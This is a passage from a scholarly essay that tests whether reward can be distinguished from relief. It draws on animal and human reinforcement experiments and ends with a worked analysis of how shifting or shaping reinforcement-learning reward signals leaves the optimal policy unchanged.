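Weiss and Laties's heat lamp experiment is the standard example of this problem. They recorded the temperature under the rats' skin along with the lever presses. One of the five rats whose records they displayed began pressing almost immediately, but most of the rats huddled and shivered for several hours without pressing. Weiss and Laties suggested that shivering may be a rat's innate way of dealing with cold, and that a rat turns to the lever only when shivering no longer stops its skin temperature from falling.

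These hours of shivering show that a state in which an animal does no work is not necessarily neutral. An observer who counted only lever presses would have concluded that the rats did not mind the cold.

Weiss and Laties also varied the power of the lamp, and the rats pressed less often when each press produced more heat. This seems to favour calling the pressing escape, but an animal can have enough of something whether we describe it as obtaining that thing or as escaping the lack of it. If the rats were pressing to obtain warmth, one might expect them to work harder for a bigger burst. They seem instead to have been making up a shortage of heat, which takes fewer presses with a stronger lamp. A hungry rat would presumably also need fewer large pellets than small ones to fill up, yet Rolls counts food as a reward.

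Food can be described in the same two ways. Experimenters normally make rats hungry before training them with food, so a rat that presses a lever for a pellet could be working for the taste or to end its hunger. Perone (2003), in *Negative effects of positive reinforcement*, argues that the distinction between positive and negative reinforcement has proven difficult in theory, and that experiments show positive reinforcement has aversive functions even when researchers draw the distinction purely by procedure.

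The argument from three states requires only that eating chocolate shows a preference for having it over not having it. It leaves open how good or bad either state is, so the fact that people eat chocolate when they are full doesn't refute it. That fact is a good objection to the view that all behaviour is really escape, because people who are full have no hunger to escape and so must be obtaining something. A defender of that view could say that they are escaping a craving, but this explains nothing if the only evidence for the craving is that they eat the chocolate.

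Even when the stimulus is shock, which everyone agrees is bad, a rat that presses a lever to prevent it also obtains a period of safety. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (2014) describes rats whose presses avoided shock and turned on a signal that lasted as long as the safe period. In test sessions, the researchers omitted the signal but kept the safe period the same. They concluded that the signal itself reinforced avoidance. A rat can therefore work to obtain a safety signal, although the signal would presumably mean nothing to it without the threat of shock.

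We cannot choose between these descriptions from the lever presses alone. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement* (2026), the same rats pressed levers for food, for contact with another rat, and to end or avoid shock. While they were learning about shock, they still earned close to the maximum of 30 food and 30 social reinforcers. By the end of training, they failed to respond on only about one in twelve shock trials. An observer who saw only that a rat pressed its lever reliably could not tell which of these outcomes it was pressing for.

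### Premack's rule

The psychologist David Premack reached a relational view of reward by comparing activities instead of stimuli. In *Towards Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he considered what happens when an animal has to do something it does rarely in order to do something it does often. Suppose a rat with free access to pellets eats them at a certain rate, and the experimenter then requires a bar press for each pellet. In the idealized case, the rate of pressing should rise toward the rate at which the rat had eaten freely. Premack acknowledged that the actual relation was not this simple.

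Premack later stated the idea as two rules in *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom*. In any pair of activities, the more probable one will reward the less probable one, and the less probable one will punish the more probable one. To find the probabilities, he gave the animal free access to both activities and measured how long it spent on each. He used time because eating and running have no other common unit. This measure is convenient but questionable, since an animal could spend little time on something that matters to it a great deal.

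The rules imply that food should stop being a reward if another activity is more probable than eating. Premack tested this in 1958 with well-fed children, a pinball machine and a dispenser of chocolate sweets. When both were freely available, 61 per cent of the first graders spent more time playing than eating. These "players" ate five sweets on average, but 26 when they had to eat in order to play. Sweets did not reward playing when the players had to play in order to eat. For the other children, the "eaters", sweets did reward playing.

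Rats show the same reversal. Premack, Schaeffer and Hundt (1964), in *Reinforcement of drinking by running*, made rats lick a water tube 10 to 300 times to unlock a running wheel for 2 to 20 seconds. The rats licked more often, and the length of their licking bursts changed from the operant level. Eisenberger and colleagues (1967) noted that Premack had also shown, in the same rats, that whichever of running and drinking was more probable rewarded the other.

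An experiment with monkeys comes closest to the argument from three states. Premack (1963) gave four Cebus monkeys, which he had not deprived of food, several mechanical devices to play with. In his later account, they spent the most time on a hinged door, less on a lever and the least on a crank. The chance to press the lever rewarded turning the crank but did not reward opening the door. Premack wrote in 1963 that the item in the middle "both is and is not a reinforcer". The question of whether pressing the lever is a reward is therefore incomplete, and Premack completed it by adding "With respect to what other response?"

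The evidence from the monkeys may be weaker than it looks. According to Premack's later essay, the prediction held for all four, but Eisenberger and colleagues mention only one monkey in their summary. The experiment also supports only half of the argument. It shows that the lever fails to reward opening the door, but the argument needs the lever to punish it as well. An animal can usually decline an activity it doesn't care for, so merely making the activity available is not much of a punisher.

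Premack and his student James Terhune supplied the other half in the 1970s by forcing rats to run instead of letting them choose to. They first gave mildly thirsty rats repeated ten-second opportunities to drink, run or press a lever, and calculated how often the rats took each one. Drinking was the most probable, followed by running and then pressing. Terhune and Premack then attached a motor to the running wheel, so that pressing the lever forced the rat to run in one condition and drinking did in the other. The rats pressed the lever more often when it made them run, and drank less often when drinking made them run.

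So the same forced running was a reward for pressing and a punisher for drinking, which makes it an experimental example of what the 15 °C chamber illustrated. The order of events can produce the same result with a single activity. In 1963, Alan Hundt and Premack found that rats would work both to start running and to stop it. Under Rolls's definitions, running is then a reward for a rat that has yet to run and a punisher for one that has run enough.

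Premack also took Terhune's experiment as evidence that reward and punishment are equivalent except for their sign, because rats whose pressing increased steeply with the probability of running also reduced their drinking steeply. The inference is not very secure. Some rats might react more strongly than others to anything that happens to them, and they would then show steep slopes in both conditions even if reward and punishment were separate processes.

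Premack's rules don't need a neutral baseline, because they apply regardless of why an activity is probable. Eating counts as a reward for a starving rat in the same way as playing pinball does for a well-fed child. Premack contrasts both reward and punishment with freedom, meaning free access to everything. A rat that has to run in order to eat must either run more than it would choose to or eat less, and either way it would rather have free access. Freedom is therefore the best of these situations for the rat, not a neutral state between better and worse ones.

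### Animals that work for shock

Researchers have trained squirrel monkeys to keep pressing a lever when it produces only electric shock, the stimulus one would most expect to be a punisher in all circumstances.

McKearney (1969) began with monkeys that could postpone shocks by pressing. He then added a fixed-interval schedule, under which the first press after a set period produced a shock, and the monkeys pressed faster. Next he removed the postponement, so the monkeys received only the shocks they produced themselves. They kept pressing for a long time, speeding up as each interval went on. When he stopped the shocks, they pressed less, and when he brought the shocks back, they resumed.

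These monkeys appear to be working for shock, although they had earlier worked to postpone it. Taken literally, Rolls's definitions make shock a punisher at the start of the experiment and a reward at the end, even though the shock did not change physically.

Researchers disagree about why the monkeys pressed. Their history may have turned shock into a reinforcer, or they may still have been trying to avoid it. They had learned that pressing postpones shock, and nothing in the new procedure made it obvious that this had stopped being true. McKearney's test without shocks fits both explanations. The monkeys pressed less when pressing had no consequence, as they would if shock had become a reinforcer. But a monkey that presses to avoid shock would also have less reason to press once the shocks stopped, and would have a reason to start again when they returned.

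A third explanation relies on the timing of the presses. After a long pause, the interval is more likely to have run out, so the next press is more likely to produce a shock. The schedule may therefore punish slow pressing and leave the monkeys pressing quickly. On this explanation, shock is a punisher throughout, even though pressing produces it. Laurence, Hineline and Bersh (1994) investigated timing in *The puzzle of responding maintained by response-contingent shock*. They first established the behaviour in four squirrel monkeys, then made the shocks depend partly on how the monkeys spaced their presses.

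These results are weaker evidence for the relational view than Terhune's, because they may only show that "will work for" is hard to apply. To decide whether the monkeys are working for the shock or in spite of it, we need to know how the shock affects each press, and we can't tell that from the overall rate of pressing.

### Strengthening and weakening

Michael gave up the distinction between adding and removing but kept the distinction between changes that strengthen an action and changes that weaken it. The second distinction does not depend on how the change is described. If pressing a lever raises the temperature around a rat from 15 to 25 °C, the rat will press more, and if pressing lowers it from 15 to 5 °C, the rat will press less.

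Rolls might be able to use this, since his 1990 definitions separated rewards from punishers in the same way. If the baseline is the operant level at 15 °C, the warm chamber is a reward and the cold chamber is a punisher, which agrees with common sense.

But the experimenter chose to start at 15 °C. A move to the 15 °C chamber strengthens an action if the rat starts at 5 °C and weakens it if the rat starts at 25 °C, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. Comparing the action with its operant level therefore shows whether the change made the rat's situation better or worse, but not whether the situation was good to begin with.

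Rats that huddle and shiver for hours in the cold press a lever very rarely, so their operant level may be close to zero. An experimenter could then easily see a consequence strengthen pressing, but would have trouble seeing one weaken it.

Even the difference between strengthening and weakening is not entirely firm. When an animal presses less, it does something else more, and one could say that the consequence strengthened the alternative. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* (2024) used a reinforcement-learning model and found that leaving out a reward is better understood as reinforcing "doing nothing" than as punishing "doing". A puff of air, however, clearly punished responding. This suggests that some punishers affect learning differently from missed rewards. That would help Rolls distinguish punishers from missed rewards, but not pleasure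 from relief, since the arrival of a reward and the end of a punisher both strengthen the action before them.

### Pleasure and relief

If the argument holds, the four directions of Rolls's contingency diagram reduce to two. Pleasure and relief are both responses to a change for the better, and fear and frustration are both responses to a change for the worse, unless something like the air-puff result can separate fear from frustration. Much of the theory would be unaffected, including Rolls's account of the intensity of emotions and the differences between reinforcers. But his definitions would give him no basis for saying that the rat under the lamp is relieved rather than pleased.

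*Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* (2021) reports that participants performed equally well under the different kinds of reinforcement, but that negative reinforcement produced different emotional reactions and different electrical activity in the brain from the other kinds. The distinction between pleasure and relief may therefore be real.

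Rolls cannot simply take the distinction between gaining and escaping from that study, because the experimenters had decided in advance which participants were gaining something and which were only escaping something. He also explains emotions by rewards and punishers, so he can't use relief to identify the punisher whose ending is supposed to explain that relief.

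## Attempts to find a neutral state in animals

An animal's choice between two states shows only which one it prefers, so researchers who want to keep the distinction between obtaining a good state and escaping a bad one have looked for other evidence. Their best argument is that bad states have effects besides making an animal leave. For example, cold rats shiver and frightened rats freeze. If signs like these always accompany bad states and never neutral ones, an experimenter could use them to find a neutral baseline without relying on preferences.

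Lambert and colleagues collect several proposed differences between positive and negative reinforcement. The two might affect the body differently, produce different feelings, or begin from situations that provoke different competing behaviour. Any of these differences could be real, but it would not help Rolls if the experimenter had to decide which state is neutral before looking for the difference.

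### Competing behaviour

The psychologist Charles Catania based his criterion on Weiss and Laties's rats, which huddled and shivered before they pressed the lever. A huddled rat is not pressing, so the cold provokes behaviour that competes with the action that would end it. Catania treated this as a mark of escape. An experimenter can apply the test without knowing which temperature is neutral, by watching what the animal does before and after the consequence and checking whether the earlier situation provoked behaviour that interfered with the action.

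Shock fits this criterion well. Gentry, Lee and Roesch (2016), in *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens predicts approach and avoidance*, trained ten rats with three sounds. Pressing a lever earned food after one sound, prevented a shock after another, and did nothing after the third. The rats froze more after the shock sound than after the others. In half of the 18 recorded sessions, they also pressed less on shock trials than on trials where pressing did nothing, and received a shock on 19 per cent of all trials. Only a third of the trials involved shock, so they received more than half of the shocks they could have avoided. In the other sessions they received about one in seven.

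Freezing seems to have kept these rats from taking the only action that would have helped them. Signals for food, by contrast, generally arouse animals and make them more likely to act. Zoo trainers see something similar when an animal is afraid of them. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* describes how trainers used distance alone to change the fearful or aggressive behaviour of a black bear, a muskox and a flock of parrots, and introduced food only later.

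Baron and Galizio replied that hunger provokes competing behaviour too. A hungry rat may sniff and search around its chamber instead of pressing the lever, and it stops searching once it has eaten. By Catania's criterion, food would then be an escape from hunger. Counting only defensive behaviour, such as freezing, could exclude searching, but the experimenter would already have to know which situations are bad, because "defensive" means that the animal is responding to something bad.

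Another problem is that whether behaviour competes depends on what the experimenter requires the animal to do. Freezing interferes with pressing a lever but helps an animal stay in the start box of Solomon's alley. Gentry and colleagues note that how hard avoidance is to learn depends greatly on whether the required response conflicts with the animal's fear reaction or agrees with it. A rat could be equally afraid in the lever and alley tasks but show competing behaviour only in the lever task.

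According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research for practitioners, the behaviour analyst Philip Hineline looked for the difference in how consequences relate to responding over time. The cold is present while a rat is learning to end it, whereas food usually appears only after the press. This asymmetry could explain why cold and shock disrupt the behaviour that ends them. But it concerns the timing of events, and a state can last a long time without being bad.

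### Severity of deprivation

Sidman suggested looking at how deprived the animal is. On this criterion, food is a positive reinforcer for a moderately hungry rat but a negative reinforcer for a starving rat, because it ends starvation. An experimenter could vary how long the rat has gone without food and look for the point where food changes from a positive to a negative reinforcer.

The distinction between positive and negative reinforcement mattered to Sidman partly because he defined coercion, in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (1993), as control through punishment, the threat of punishment, or negative reinforcement. If severe hunger turns food into a negative reinforcer, then making a starving person work for a meal is coercion, while offering lunch to someone with an ordinary appetite is not. Most people would probably agree, and this is the best argument for the criterion.

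The usual reply is that nobody can say where hunger becomes starvation. Suppose a rat presses a lever 10 times for a pellet when it is slightly underweight, 20 times when it is thinner and 40 times when it is thinner still. This shows that food matters more to the rat as it loses weight, but not that there is a point at which it stops working for food and starts working against hunger. Even a sudden jump from 20 presses to 200 would show only that the rat's preference for eating over not eating had become much stronger.

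Physiologists might be able to define a threshold, such as the weight at which a rat's body begins to break down muscle. That threshold would at least not depend on the rat's lever pressing. But it would measure harm to the body, and Rolls's rewards are not always good for the body, since animals work for saccharin, which has no calories.

The kind of deprivation matters as well as its severity. In one early experiment, a signal that had accompanied dry food was a positive reinforcer, but it could act as a negative reinforcer when the animal was short of water. Applying Sidman's criterion to that signal would require a separate threshold for thirst, and perhaps another for every combination of hunger and thirst.

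Baron and Galizio's review drew a series of replies in 2006. Sidman asked whether they wanted more than new terminology, because calling both positive and negative reinforcement "reinforcement" would not settle whether a teacher who uses one of them is coercing a child.

Lambert and colleagues cite Lattal and Lattal (2006), *And Yet …*, among the commentators who thought that experiments could address how to distinguish the two kinds of reinforcement if researchers kept the strength of the animal's motivation, the qualities of the stimulus and the procedure the same for both. This is sensible advice, and it answers the complaint that most comparisons of food with shock compare two very different stimuli. It is harder to follow for deprivation. A researcher can match hunger to cold by finding levels at which a rat works equally hard for food and for heat, but this equates two improvements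 without showing whether either began from a state worse than neutral.

Staats (2006), in *Positive and Negative Reinforcers*, pointed out that operant conditioning never happens alone. When an experimenter rewards an animal's action with food, the food also produces automatic reactions, and other stimuli can come to produce them through classical conditioning, as when dogs learn to salivate at a bell. This helps defenders of the distinction, because these reactions might differ between food and shock even when both strengthen pressing equally. But Rolls could not easily use them in his definitions, because he deliberately leaves automatic reactions out.

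### Starting and stopping

A more direct test is to give a resting animal a switch that controls a stimulus. If the animal works to turn the stimulus on, the stimulus is a reward. If the experimenter turns it on and the animal works to turn it off, it is a punisher. If the animal does neither, the stimulus is neutral.

Lambert and colleagues ran a version of this test, sorting songs and alarms by whether students chose them over silence. They used sounds partly because the absence of a song does not mean the presence of an alarm. They deliberately avoided changes such as hot to cold, where the absence of one means the presence of the other. Silence was the resting state, and the test could not show whether silence itself was pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

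This matters little for a student in a quiet room, but a great deal when the resting state is bad. For example, the rat that prefers the warmest of three chambers, at 5, 15 and 25 °C, might have a switch that fills its chamber with air at 15 °C.

| Temperature at rest | Does the rat work to switch the 15 °C air on? | Does it work to switch the air off? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | Yes | No | Reward |
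| 15 °C | No | No | Neutral |
| 25 °C | No | Yes | Punisher |

Suppose that 15 °C is mildly unpleasant for this rat. Then only the last row is correct. When the rat starts at 5 °C, it works for the 15 °C air because that air is less unpleasant, so the test classifies a mildly bad state as a reward. When the rat starts at 15 °C, it ignores the switch because the switch changes nothing, so the test classifies the same state as neutral.

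One could change the test to allow only a resting state that the animal would not work to leave. This rules out 5 °C and 15 °C, but it leaves only the best state available. If the rat likes 25 °C best, it will work to return there from cooler or hotter air, so every change from 25 °C is a punisher and warmth can only be relief. That may be true of temperature, but the same rule gives an odd result for taste. If a rat has its favourite sugar solution, it will prefer that to plain water, so the test would classify plain water as a punisher.

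An animal may also appear neutral because the test is too weak to reveal a preference. Requejo-Mendoza, Arias-Montaño and Gutierrez (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens D2-expressing neurons*, used light to silence certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice, a region deep in the forebrain that is involved in reward. When the light came on in only one half of a box, the mice did not avoid that half, so silencing these neurons looked neutral. But when each half contained a fatty food pellet, the mice preferred to eat where the light stayed off.

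The researchers then put the mice in a round arena 50 centimetres across, where the light kept coming on unless the mouse was inside a 10-centimetre circle in the middle. The circle covers only 4 per cent of the floor, so a mouse wandering at random would seldom be in it. In this test the mice avoided the light. The researchers concluded that silencing the neurons puts mice in a negative state that falls short of full aversion. From the first test alone, they might have mistaken a mildly bad state for a neutral one.

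An animal can also work to turn the same stimulus on and off. In an experiment published in 1978, pressing one lever produced shocks, pressing another ended the shock schedule, and the animals pressed both. When the experimenters swapped the levers' functions, the animals' patterns of pressing swapped too. The start-and-stop test gives no result in this case. As with the monkeys that kept pressing for shock in McKearney's experiment, whether an animal works to turn a stimulus on can depend heavily on the schedule.

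Lambert and colleagues extended the comparison of starting and stopping by measuring how much work each student would do to start or stop a sound. They raised the number of addition problems required from one to two, three, five, eight and so on, until the student stopped working. One student, Mike, solved up to 21 problems on average for a song and up to 22 to turn off a vacuum cleaner. The other two students' pairs of sounds were about as evenly matched. Yet when the students could choose between working for the song and working to end the noise, all three always chose the song.

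The students' choices do not show that gaining is better than escaping, because a student who chose to work against the noise first had to listen to it. Suppose that noise, silence and the song have values of 1, 2 and 3. Turning off the noise and turning on the song are both improvements of 1, so the student should work equally hard for each. But working for the song means moving from 2 to 3, whereas working against the noise means moving from 1 to 2, which starts and ends at a lower value. Shifting all three values by the same amount would not change this, so we would expect the same choices even if nothing had a natural zero.

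### Animals in pain and animals without it

Pain researchers have developed a test that doesn't depend on the starting point the experimenter chooses for the animal. They needed one because a rat with a damaged nerve may be in constant pain without showing it. The standard tests measure how quickly the rat pulls its paw away from a touch, which is little evidence of how it feels when nobody is touching it.

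King, Vera-Portocarrero and colleagues (2009), in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain*, reasoned that because pain relief is rewarding, a painkiller that does not reward a healthy animal should reward one in constant pain. They tested this with conditioned place preference, a method in which an animal receives a drug in one distinctive place and researchers later measure how much time it chooses to spend there. Drugs that produced no place preference in healthy rats did produce one in injured rats.

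*Spinal TRPA1 Contributes to the Mechanical Hypersensitivity Effect Induced by Netrin-1* (2022) describes how such a test works. The rats first explored a box with three chambers, whose floors and wall patterns differed. For 15 minutes, the researchers recorded how long each rat spent in each chamber, and they excluded any rat that spent more than 12 minutes in one of the two chambers they planned to use. On each of the next two days, they gave every rat salt water in the morning and put it in one chamber for 30 minutes. Four hours later they gave it clonidine, a pain-relieving drug, and put it in the opposite chamber. A rat in pain should later prefer the clonidine chamber.

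The method can also detect aversion. The 2013 review *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* reports that rodents avoid a chamber where they received irritant injections of formalin or acetic acid.

Mice show the same pattern as King's rats. In *Skin/Muscle Incision and Retraction Induces Evoked and Spontaneous Pain in Mice* (2019), mice that had an operation spent similar amounts of time in the two chambers before training and more time in the clonidine chamber afterwards. Mice that had only a sham operation developed no preference.

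These experiments compare injured rats with healthy ones, not with their own earlier state. Healthy rats are indifferent to clonidine, which suggests that the drug has nothing to relieve in them and is not pleasant in itself. If they had also been in some pain, they should have preferred the clonidine chamber too, and the experimenter would have noticed. The test can therefore reveal that a resting state is bad, which the start-and-stop test could not do for the rat at 15 °C.

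The clonidine test identifies a neutral state only for pain. A healthy rat might still be hungry, cold or bored in its cage, and clonidine would not relieve any of these. This limit is less of a problem for Rolls because he gives each primary reinforcer its own diagram, so he would need a separate test for each one anyway.

The greater difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to food. If a drug that rewards only animals in pain does so by relieving pain, then food that rewards only hungry animals should do so by relieving hunger, yet Rolls counts its taste as a reward. King and colleagues could assume that injury is worse than health because everyone knows that pain is bad. Without that assumption, their result shows only that the drug improves an injured rat's state and leaves a healthy rat's state unchanged.

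In a later study of rats with injured spinal nerves, researchers destroyed part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The rats no longer preferred a place where they had received pain relief, but they were still oversensitive to touch, and the same damage did not stop cocaine from being rewarding. The researchers suggested that the damage had removed the unpleasantness of the pain, which left nothing for the treatment to relieve. If so, the brain may still use a single process to value relief and other rewards as improvements, and these rats had less room to improve.

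Negative results are hard to interpret too. *Cingulate Alpha-2A Adrenoceptors Mediate the Effects of Clonidine on Spontaneous Pain* (2017) found no preference for the clonidine chamber in mice 14 days after a nerve injury, although the drug made them less sensitive to touch. The experiment used only ten injured mice and five comparison mice. The constant pain may have gone by then, or the test may have failed to detect it, as the first test in Requejo-Mendoza's experiment failed to detect a mildly negative state.

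### Drugs and dopamine

If obtaining and escaping were different processes in the brain, some drugs might affect one more than the other. In 1964, Roger Kelleher and William Morse tested this by giving amphetamine, a stimulant, and chlorpromazine, a drug used to treat psychosis, to monkeys that pressed either for food or to end a signal that accompanied shock. The drugs' effects depended far more on the schedule of reinforcement and the monkeys' rate of pressing than on whether the monkeys were pressing for food or to end the signal.

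This counts against a simple division between a reward system and an escape system, at least for those drugs. But a drug that speeds up or slows down pressing in general might hide a difference in motivation, just as a sedative would slow both someone running for a bus and someone running from a dog.

Gentry and colleagues measured something closer to motivation, the release of the chemical messenger dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, at intervals of less than a second while their rats listened to the three sounds. On trials where the rats went on to press, dopamine rose more after the food and shock sounds than after the neutral sound, and the difference between food and shock was not significant. Once the lever appeared, dopamine was higher on food trials than on shock or neutral trials.

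Together, the dopamine and freezing results come closer than any other result to what Rolls needs. Dopamine separated the neutral sound from the food and shock sounds, and freezing separated the shock sound from the food sound. Lever presses alone would have been misleading, because across all sessions the rats pressed about as often after the neutral sound as after the shock sound.

But the researchers decided that the third kind of trial was neutral when they designed the experiment, because the rat got nothing in those trials, whatever it did. The neutral sound might be a relief to a rat that has just heard the shock sound several times, and a disappointment to a hungry rat waiting for the food sound. An experimenter could test this by mixing the same neutral sound with only food trials in some sessions and only shock trials in others. If the rats reacted to it differently in the two kinds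 of session, it would be neutral only by comparison with the alternatives.

Dopamine alone would also be a poor measure of how good or bad something is. It rose both for something rats like and for something they fear. On neutral and shock trials, rats pressed less when release was high. In sessions where rats avoided shock poorly, release did not differ among the three sounds. In the other sessions, it seems to have reflected whether a sound mattered to the rat.

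### Gaining money and not losing it

Experiments on people have an advantage over those on animals, because researchers can make a gain and a loss exactly the same size. Magoon, Critchfield and colleagues (2017), in *Are positive and negative reinforcement "different"?*, gave people a choice between two tasks. One earned money, and the other prevented the loss of money. The schedules and the feedback were the same for both. The researchers wanted to know how closely people's choices followed the payoffs, which they could measure with the equation

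log(B₁/B₂) = a × log(R₁/R₂) + log b.

B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of work a person does on each task, R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reinforcement, and b is any constant bias towards one task. The slope, a, measures sensitivity. If one task is reinforced four times as often as the other and there is no bias, a person with a slope of 1 does four times as much work on it, while a person with a slope of 0.5 does only twice as much.

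Slopes were steeper when one task earned money and the other prevented losses than when both tasks earned money. People apparently found it easier to keep track of two payoffs of different kinds. Magoon and colleagues concluded that positive and negative reinforcement are functionally different. In a control experiment with only one type of consequence, they also found that the unequal feedback in traditional schedules was enough to produce a difference. Many older comparisons may therefore have found a difference in feedback and attributed it to the kind of reinforcement.

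The data came from Magoon's dissertation (2005), *Response-Consequence Contingency Discriminability When Positive and Negative Reinforcement Compete in Concurrent Schedules*, which tested a theory that predicts steeper slopes whenever two consequences differ in type. On that theory, a choice between apples and oranges should also produce steeper slopes than a choice between apples and apples, so steeper slopes don't show that one of the consequences is a kind of escape. Each of the dissertation's four experiments had only three participants. They could tell gains from avoided losses only because the money they already had gave them a reference point.

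In *Comparing positive and negative reinforcement*, Nevin and Mandell (2017) proposed quantitative experiments that could test more thoroughly whether the two differ in function. They called their proposal a "fantasy experiment" and discussed the scientific and ethical concerns it would raise.

People might feel differently about working for gains and working to prevent losses, even if they perform similarly. In a 1985 experiment, groups of three people worked for a shared account. On some days every unit of work added money, and on others they earned nothing and had to complete a set amount of work to keep what they already had. They spoke more aggressively on the days when they could only prevent losses. Their performance did not clearly depend on the arrangement, although one person stopped working and another became less productive while preventing losses.

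Performance is not always equal. *By Carrot or by Stick* (2024) found that people learned a hidden rule more accurately with encouraging facial feedback than with discouraging feedback, and compared the two types of feedback to positive and negative reinforcement. The comparison is loose, since an angry face after a mistake could equally be a punishment.

*Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* reports an experiment with a stricter design. The researchers divided 94 students into four groups, who learned by trial and error which of two Japanese characters was more often correct. One group started with 50 yuan and gained 0.2 yuan for each correct choice. Another also started with 50 yuan, but lost 0.2 yuan at the start of every trial and got it back if the choice was correct. The third group had a mixture of the two arrangements,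 and the fourth received a fixed payment.

After 100 trials with 70 correct, students in the gaining group would have 64 yuan in their accounts and those in the escaping group would have 44. The escaping group gets 0.2 yuan less per trial, whatever the student chooses, but a correct choice is worth 0.2 yuan more than a wrong one in both groups, so the incentive to learn is the same.

The escaping group reported more positive feelings and less fatigue afterwards than the other groups, though the difference from the gaining group was smaller. The researchers had expected the escaping group to feel worse. Its members' brain activity also differed less between right and wrong answers. The mood results are the opposite of what one would predict from the angry groups of 1985, so a researcher could not use bad moods as a reliable sign that someone is escaping.

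It is also unclear whether these students felt what Rolls calls relief. The questionnaire had scales for joviality, self-assurance, fatigue and several other feelings, but none for relief. The nearest was probably serenity, and the answers on that scale were too inconsistent to be reliable. Here too, the researchers chose the neutral baseline, a balance of 50 yuan.

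## What adding a constant to every reward signal does to the definitions

The reward signals of a reinforcement learner are numbers that its designer chooses, so the designer can add a constant to all of them and check whether the agent behaves differently, which nobody can do with everything a rat feels. If the agent behaves the same, its behaviour cannot show where zero was. Whether it behaves the same depends mainly on whether the task can end and whether the agent has finished learning.

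### Tasks that never end

Suppose an agent receives the reward signals R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on forever, and the designer adds a constant c to each one. With a discount factor γ below 1, the new return is

(R₁ + c) + γ(R₂ + c) + γ²(R₃ + c) + … = G₀ + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G₀ + c/(1 − γ),

because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, adding 1 to every signal adds 10 to the return. The agent gets this extra 10 whatever it does, so the value of every state rises by 10 under every policy. An action that was worth 3 more than another is still worth 3 more, and the best policy is still the best.

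Some designers instead compare policies by their average reward signal per step, without discounting. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Centering* that a shift does not change this ranking either, because it raises every policy's average by c. Suppose each press of a lever adds −0.2 to the signal and produces one step of warmth, which adds 1, while a step in the cold adds 0. Pressing on every step averages 0.8 and never pressing averages 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every signal, the averages become −0.2 and −1, and pressing is still ahead by 0.8.

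Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the best actions unchanged in a task of fixed length. One of the university exercises in TUM's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* is to prove this for a task in which reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and running into the edge of the world gives −1. If n steps remain, the constant adds nc to the undiscounted return, whichever action the agent takes next. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, similarly calculates that the total reward of an agent that lives for exactly T steps rises by Tc, so its best sequence of actions stays the same.

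Tomasik also mentions a rare exception, in which a robot displays its last reward signal to a roboticist and can see the roboticist smile at positive numbers and frown at negative ones. A shift then changes what the robot sees, so it may change what the robot does. The derivation assumes that nothing in the environment depends on the numbers themselves.

### The heat lamp in numbers

Suppose an agent is in the position of Weiss and Laties's rats, with γ = 0.9. A step in the cold gives a reward signal of 0, a step in the warm gives 1, and pressing the lever subtracts 0.2. For simplicity, one press turns the lamp on permanently, starting from the next step.

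If the agent never presses, it receives 0 forever, so staying in the cold is worth 0. If it presses now, it receives −0.2 on this step and 1 on every later step. The later signals are worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9, so pressing is worth 8.8. The table also shows what happens if the designer subtracts 0.5 or 1 from every signal.

| Subtracted from every signal | A step in the cold | A step in the warm | Value of staying cold | Value of pressing | Gap |
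|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −1.2 | 8.8 |

If an agent receives a reward signal of 0 for cold and 1 for warmth, it seems to be obtaining something, since cold carries no penalty. Subtracting 1 from both signals makes it seem to be escaping something, since the signal for warmth is now 0 and even the agent's best policy has a negative value.

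Rolls's tests do not detect this difference. In all three versions, the agent works for warmth and acts to escape the cold, so warmth is a reward and cold is a punisher. Measuring how hard the agent will work does not reveal the difference either, because the agent will accept any penalty below 9 for a press, whatever the designer has subtracted. This result extends the subtraction in the three-state argument to an agent that looks ahead.

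If we use the signs of the reward signals to decide between pleasure and relief, we rely on a choice by the designer that doesn't affect anything the agent does.

### Other changes that preserve the best policy

Adding a constant to every reward signal is one of many changes that do not alter the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues these changes, because people who try to infer an agent's reward signals from its behaviour need to know what they cannot recover.

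The best-known change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the signal for moving from s to s′. Along any endless path these additions cancel, except for the −Φ(s) at the start. Each state's value therefore falls by its potential whatever the agent does next, which leaves the comparison between actions in that state unchanged.

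If every state has the same potential k, the designer adds the constant γk − k to every signal. With γ at 0.9, adding 1 to every signal is the same as giving every state a potential of −10. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) prove this special case directly, showing that adding (1 − γ)c to every signal adds c to every value and leaves the differences between states and the advantage of each action unchanged.

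Giving states different potentials can reverse the order of their values as well as move the zero. In the heat-lamp example, give the cold state a potential of 0 and the warm state a potential of 10. Staying in the cold still gives a reward of 0. Pressing now gives an immediate reward of −0.2 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8.8, and each step in the warm gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Under the best policy, the cold state is now worth 8.8 and the warm state is worth 0, yet the agent still presses and still doesn't return to the cold. Its behaviour therefore doesn't determine which state has the higher value, but it does show how the agent ranks the actions available in each state, which is all that Rolls's tests require.

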